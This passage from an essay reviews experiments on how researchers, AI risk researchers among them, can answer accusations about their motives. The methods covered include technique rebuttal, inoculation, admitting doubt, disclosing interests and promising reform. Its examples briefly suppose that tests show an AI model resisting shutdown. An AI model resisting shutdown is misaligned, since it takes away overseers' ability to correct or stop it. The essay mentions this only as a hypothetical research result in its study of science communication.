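Ruth's best reply at the hearing covered her donors, her transcripts and the bill's effect on small firms. If these results carry over, she could leave out part of that reply when she has only ten seconds on television. The theorists would tell her to keep whatever answers the actual objection, and the experiments don't contradict that.

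Replies also helped most where the misinformation had done the most harm. American conservatives were more easily swayed against vaccination than liberals, but they also benefited more from hearing the technique explained. Rebuttals did not backfire with suspicious audiences in these experiments, despite fears that they would.

Technique rebuttal means naming the trick and explaining why it is a trick, as Mr Smith does, rather than just saying "that's an ad hominem". Till and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that detailed corrections worked better than just calling a claim wrong. This supports van Eemeren and Houtlosser's advice to say exactly where a remark goes wrong, but not their worry that naming the rule will bore or distract people. Perhaps naming it does no harm as long as an explanation follows.

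This kind of reply would naturally suit an attack on motives. In *ESMH Summer School 2023*, a set of slides on techniques of denial, Schmid (2023) gives the example of a critic who says that Schmid is very young and only looking for a great career, so people should be sceptical when he claims that health communication works. The rebuttal would be that his age and ambition have no bearing on whether it works.

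But technique rebuttal assumes that the critic is using a trick. Mr Miller's demand is unreasonable whoever makes it. The question about Daniel's shares is reasonable, but Daniel could use technique rebuttal to make it look like a trick. Nobody has tested whether audiences would notice. If they wouldn't, training AI company staff in technique rebuttal would help them avoid questions they ought to answer.

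### Warning people in advance

Speakers can also warn an audience about a misleading argument before the audience hears it, which psychologists call inoculation. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) included a test of this with 13,000 Americans. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message told readers that scientists agree that humans are warming the climate, and warned them about fake debates that hide this agreement. The message changed beliefs, but no message in the study persuaded people to give more money to environmental causes.

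Because the message did both things, its success can't be credited to the warning alone. The warning was also about fake debates rather than attacks on scientists' motives. A closer test is under way in a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists. Its plan, *Preregistration* (2026), lists 20 short interventions chosen from more than 100 proposals. One tells readers that oil companies have spent decades paying for propaganda against climate science and the credibility of climate scientists. The researchers registered the plan in April 2026, before collecting any data.

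Its design avoids several weaknesses of the older experiments. Participants will rate climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately, and report their beliefs about climate change and the policies they support. About a week later, the researchers will again question participants who saw one of the five most effective messages. The results will show whether the oil company message raises trust without changing beliefs, or the other way round.

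AI risk researchers would find this message hard to copy even if it works. It has a simple villain, an industry that attacks scientists to protect its profits. In AI, companies and investors have attacked the warnings, but other companies have issued some of the loudest warnings. Researchers would honestly have to tell people that both sides have a financial interest, and that might make people distrust everyone.

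A researcher could instead warn people about the form of the argument. Before presenting her results, Ruth could say, "You'll hear that our donors are worried about AI. They are, and that's why we've published everything." No experiment has tested this combination of warning and disclosure.

### Admitting mistakes and interests

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can. Scientists who similarly voice doubts about their own work don't seem to be harmed by it.

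*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies, conducted in German with 702 participants in total. In part of the second, people read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Kugler, about one of his old studies. Depending on the version, he said the findings were definite, said he now had some doubts about them, or said neither. Participants rated him on scales from 1 to 6.

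| What Dr Kugler said about his old findings | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility of his future research |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are definite | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Nothing about doubts | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| He has some doubts | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |

Expressing doubt made no reliable difference compared with saying nothing, but claiming certainty lowered the speaker's perceived credibility by about 0.66 standard deviations and his perceived integrity and benevolence by about 0.64. The lesson for AI risk researchers is to avoid sounding certain, especially when critics already call them fanatics.

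An admission may make someone seem less expert if it suggests carelessness. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted having overstated a result. Readers then thought he had more integrity and goodwill but less expertise. Dr Kugler and a colleague in the first study did not seem less expert, perhaps because the colleague explained that he had since learned better methods. Someone accused of bad motives could still benefit from an admission that makes them seem slightly less expert but increases their perceived integrity.

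Scientists tend to overestimate how much a failed replication will damage their reputations. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* asked scientists to imagine that others had failed to replicate a finding, either their own or a colleague's. They expected the failure to hurt their own reputations more than it hurt their opinion of the colleague. Admitting the error didn't make them think worse of a scientist, and it improved their opinion on three of the five measures.

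It is much less clear that the same is true of financial interests. A researcher who notices and corrects an error shows care, and the error is gone. But Daniel still owns his shares after disclosing them, so they remain a reason to doubt him. Lacasse and Leo's clinicians found a drug study less credible when they read that it had several conflicts of interest. Disclosure can therefore make a speaker seem more honest and still lead people to believe him less.

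That isn't necessarily a failure, since Daniel's shares are a good reason for caution. Theorists also expect concealment to do more harm than disclosure. Testing this would require comparing a speaker who mentions his shares with one whose critic reveals them. The experiments on Dr Kugler and the blogger can't replace that comparison.

The credibility ratings covered only the researcher's future work, not the finding he had just questioned. If Ruth admits that she counted some of her runs wrongly, people may trust her more but should believe that result less.

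### Denial and outside confirmation

The simplest answer to an accusation about motives is to deny it, as Anthropic did when Baker repeated Amodei's alleged prediction. None of the experiments on science compares a flat denial with an explanation or with silence. The preference for detailed corrections suggests that a bare denial is weak, but that evidence comes from claims people could check, unlike the accusation that Amodei secretly wants to crush his competitors.

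Theorists advise someone in Daniel's position to name a source that doesn't share his interests, and research on replication offers some support for this. *Preregistration* cites an earlier study which found that pointing to successful replications can increase trust in scientists. Failed replications needn't ruin that trust, as Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues (2024) report in *Facets of Trust in Science* that people can regard researchers as ethical and competent even when their results are inconsistent. So Ruth risks less than she might fear by inviting a sceptical team to repeat her shutdown tests.

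However, outside agreement seems to have only a small effect on belief. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some participants read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Their estimates of that agreement became more accurate (d = 0.47), but their own beliefs about climate change moved much less (d = 0.06 to 0.10), and their support for public action didn't directly change. The message worked better on people with little trust in climate scientists, which is promising for persuading suspicious audiences.

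AI risk researchers have no comparable agreement to report about catastrophe, though they may have it about narrower matters. If three independent teams found that a model resists being shut down, Ruth could truthfully say so without relying on anyone's forecast. But the climate message reported the agreement of an entire field, and three teams might impress people much less.

### Changing how the research is done

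If critics keep raising the same doubts, researchers could change the arrangements that cause them. They could find independent funding, publish their plans and data, or work with people who disagree with them.

Just promising to use better methods can make a researcher's future work seem much more credible. In the other part of Altenmüller and colleagues' second study, a Dr Ecker discussed reforms such as sharing data and registering studies in advance. Depending on the version, he said that he would adopt them, that he wouldn't, or that he hadn't decided. Participants rated the credibility of his future research at an average of 4.31 out of 6 if he promised reform, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46 if he refused. The gap between promising and being undecided was about 0.66 standard deviations for credibility and 0.77 for integrity and benevolence.

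In the first study, a researcher who promised to adopt some of the reforms seemed as credible as one who promised to adopt many (4.26 and 4.22, when he expressed no doubts about his earlier work). Participants gave him credit for being willing to reform, but could not see whether he kept his word. A company could exploit this by heavily publicizing a modest reform. Most participants were also well educated, and Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 people from the first study for misunderstanding what the researcher said, so less attentive audiences may respond less.

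Evidence is mixed on whether the reforms scientists have adopted increase trust. *Preregistration* cites two studies in which open-science practices increased trust. Altenmüller and colleagues cite one in which transparency made no difference to laypeople's trust in psychology, and another in which learning about reforms reduced it. One explanation is that people were shocked to hear that psychologists hadn't been doing these things all along. An institute that has always published its transcripts should say so, rather than present publishing them as a response to its critics.

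The climate experiment will test a message about funding separately. This message, one of 20, corrects mistaken beliefs about where climate scientists' money comes from and says that they receive relatively little from either public or private sources. AI safety nonprofits could use a similar message only if it were true of them. An institute that depends on two rich donors would confirm the critic's point if it described its funding. In some surveys, people trust publicly funded research more than private research, which suggests that a change of funder would help, but no experiment has followed a research group through such a change.

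The same plan includes a message from two former sceptics of climate change, a television meteorologist and a Republican former congressman, who explain why they changed their minds. This is the nearest thing in these experiments to joint work with critics, but the important difference is that former sceptics are already persuaded. In a joint study, Ruth and someone who thinks AI risk is imaginary would agree on the tests beforehand and publish the result whichever side it favoured. Nobody has measured how audiences react to such a study.

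Ruth's institute could also separate testing from campaigning by reporting the results and leaving the bill to others. *Preregistration* mentions a study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message that called for changes in behaviour or policy. If legislators react the same way, Ruth loses some of their trust by supporting the bill at the hearing where she presents her tests. The bill would lose an informed advocate, though, and the critic could still ask why the institute's donors wanted the tests.

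The arrangements that make the research more reliable are worth having even if they don't impress audiences. But a promise of reform can raise trust before anyone has done anything to deserve it.
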